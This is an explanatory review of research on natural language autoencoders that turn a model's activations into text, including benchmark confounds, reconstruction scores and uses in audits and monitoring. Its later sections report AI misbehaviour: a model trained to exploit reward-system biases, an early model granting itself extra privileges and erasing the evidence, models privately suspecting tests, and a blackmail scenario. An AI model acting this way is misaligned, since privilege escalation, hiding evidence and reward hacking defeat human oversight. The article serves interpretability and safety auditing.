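The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of question. The ordinary model did at least as well as both decoders, even though Patchscopes got credit if any of its many attempts contained the right answer.

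Li and colleagues then trained a network to recover the input text from the activations and had an ordinary model answer from the recovered text. With the activations of all tokens, this matched LIT on most of the six kinds of question. A decoder could therefore do well by inferring that the text was about the United States and supplying "dollar" from what it had learned in its own training. In a further experiment, the decoder and the target model had learned different facts, and the answers often reflected what the decoder had learned. An image decoder can similarly color grass green because grass is usually green.

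These results show that the benchmarks can't be used to separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's. They don't show that the decoders ignore the activations, which are their only source of information about the text. Li and colleagues tested older methods, but an NLA's verbaliser is also a full language model with plenty of knowledge of its own.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues avoided the problem of recovered text by decoding activations that no text had produced. They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the NLA's description of the result mentioned "queen". Across thousands of such analogies and four open models, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The rate was still 77% to 82% in cases where the activation for the word in the position of "woman" never evoked the target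 by itself. The verbaliser can't have copied "queen" from an input, but it might have used its own knowledge to infer the word from a vector that suggested royalty and women.

### When more training makes descriptions less useful

Bazzani and Mossing looked for questions that a model answers badly from the text. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked it to name the blogger's age group, the book's historical period or the essayist's native language. With almost all of the 32 prompt wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations must therefore contain information that Qwen doesn't readily give in its answers. The text contains this information too, and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. For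 a model that strong, an NLA can add little on these particular questions.

In a harder test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it chose the marked answer, the NLA's description had to reveal whether the mark had caused the mistake or Qwen would have made it anyway. The researchers knew which was true because they had also asked the question without the misleading mark. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the improved versions of the NLA raised them substantially. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite work by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change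 the answer.

Some scores fell with more training while reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and less informative about a book's period. Information that helps an auditor may do little to help reconstruct the activation, so the verbaliser learns to leave it out.

Quoting the text is one way to rebuild an activation without interpreting it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of the NLA that reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and reconstructs the last one. The longest run of tokens its descriptions copied from the text averaged 11.2, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. To test how well copying alone works, they trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA.

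So a short quotation is enough to score 0.64 on this model, without any account of its internal state. The NLA's descriptions remove almost half of the error that the quotation leaves. But an FVE means little without a baseline of this kind, as does a CLIP similarity for a picture decoded from a brain scan without the score for random input. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider copying a major problem yet, because this version did about as well as the standard one on most of their tests and better on historical period.

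### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, criticize the training objective itself. They give the example of a description that first lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says the state's purpose is to break bad news gently. The word list may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector, so the stated purpose, which is what an auditor wants to know, could be false without affecting the score.

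A little algebra makes the point precise. Let r = h − AR(z) be the error that remains after the first part of the description, and let Δ be the shift in the reconstruction when the verbaliser adds the second part. The squared error changes by

$$\|r-\Delta\|^2-\|r\|^2=\|\Delta\|^2-2\,r\cdot\Delta$$

The addition improves the score whenever $2\,r\cdot\Delta>\|\Delta\|^2$, that is, whenever it moves the reconstruction closer to h. This condition doesn't depend on whether the added words are true, so a false statement can improve the score and a true one can leave it unchanged.

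When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than losing a false one, although the trend was noisy. This could suggest that truth and closeness go together in practice. Šekrst and Geld answer that all these claims were about the input text, so the result doesn't extend to claims about what the model is doing. They also point out that losing a false but related claim worsened the reconstruction more than losing an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness.

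The rabbit and reward edits are a stronger reply because they changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept those results but say the evidence comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They add that the reward experiment shows that a state is connected to the choice of number, but not that the state is a belief. It could also be a representation of the instructions.

Šekrst and Geld's logic is sound, but the practical disagreement is smaller than their title suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses and checked their case studies by other means. The difficulty is greatest where no independent check exists, and the main example is whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description mentioned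 such a suspicion. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate but, as Šekrst and Geld object, the same would happen if the model's internal state only registered that a prompt looked artificial.

They propose testing a sample of such claims by intervention, reporting them separately from the parts that only identify the activation, and requiring stronger evidence when a mistake would be serious. The reconstructor makes the intervention test fairly easy. An auditor can edit a doubtful claim and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it does, the auditor can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and observe the output.

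### Audits and monitoring

In one trial, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the known biases of its reward system, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Agents with an NLA could discover the underlying motive without access to the training data, which agents with sparse autoencoders could not do reliably. The NLA's two halves started as copies of the model under investigation, so they already contained some information about its training. An NLA trained on a later layer produced text about specific biases but not about the reward system behind them.

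Auditors also use NLAs on models before release. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself higher system privileges than it was meant to have, then removed the evidence. They say that NLA descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

The computation required limits how widely the method can be applied. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried decoding the average of many neighbouring activations. This made it easier to detect that a model had invented a fact, because the signs were spread over the whole invented passage, but harder to find a secret word that showed up mainly at one position. Checking a random sample of tokens also risks missing evidence.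 In a test where a model could resort to blackmail, sampling 50 tokens flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written remarks did.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues for using such tools anyway because reading only a model's written output may miss more than it used to. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey concludes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
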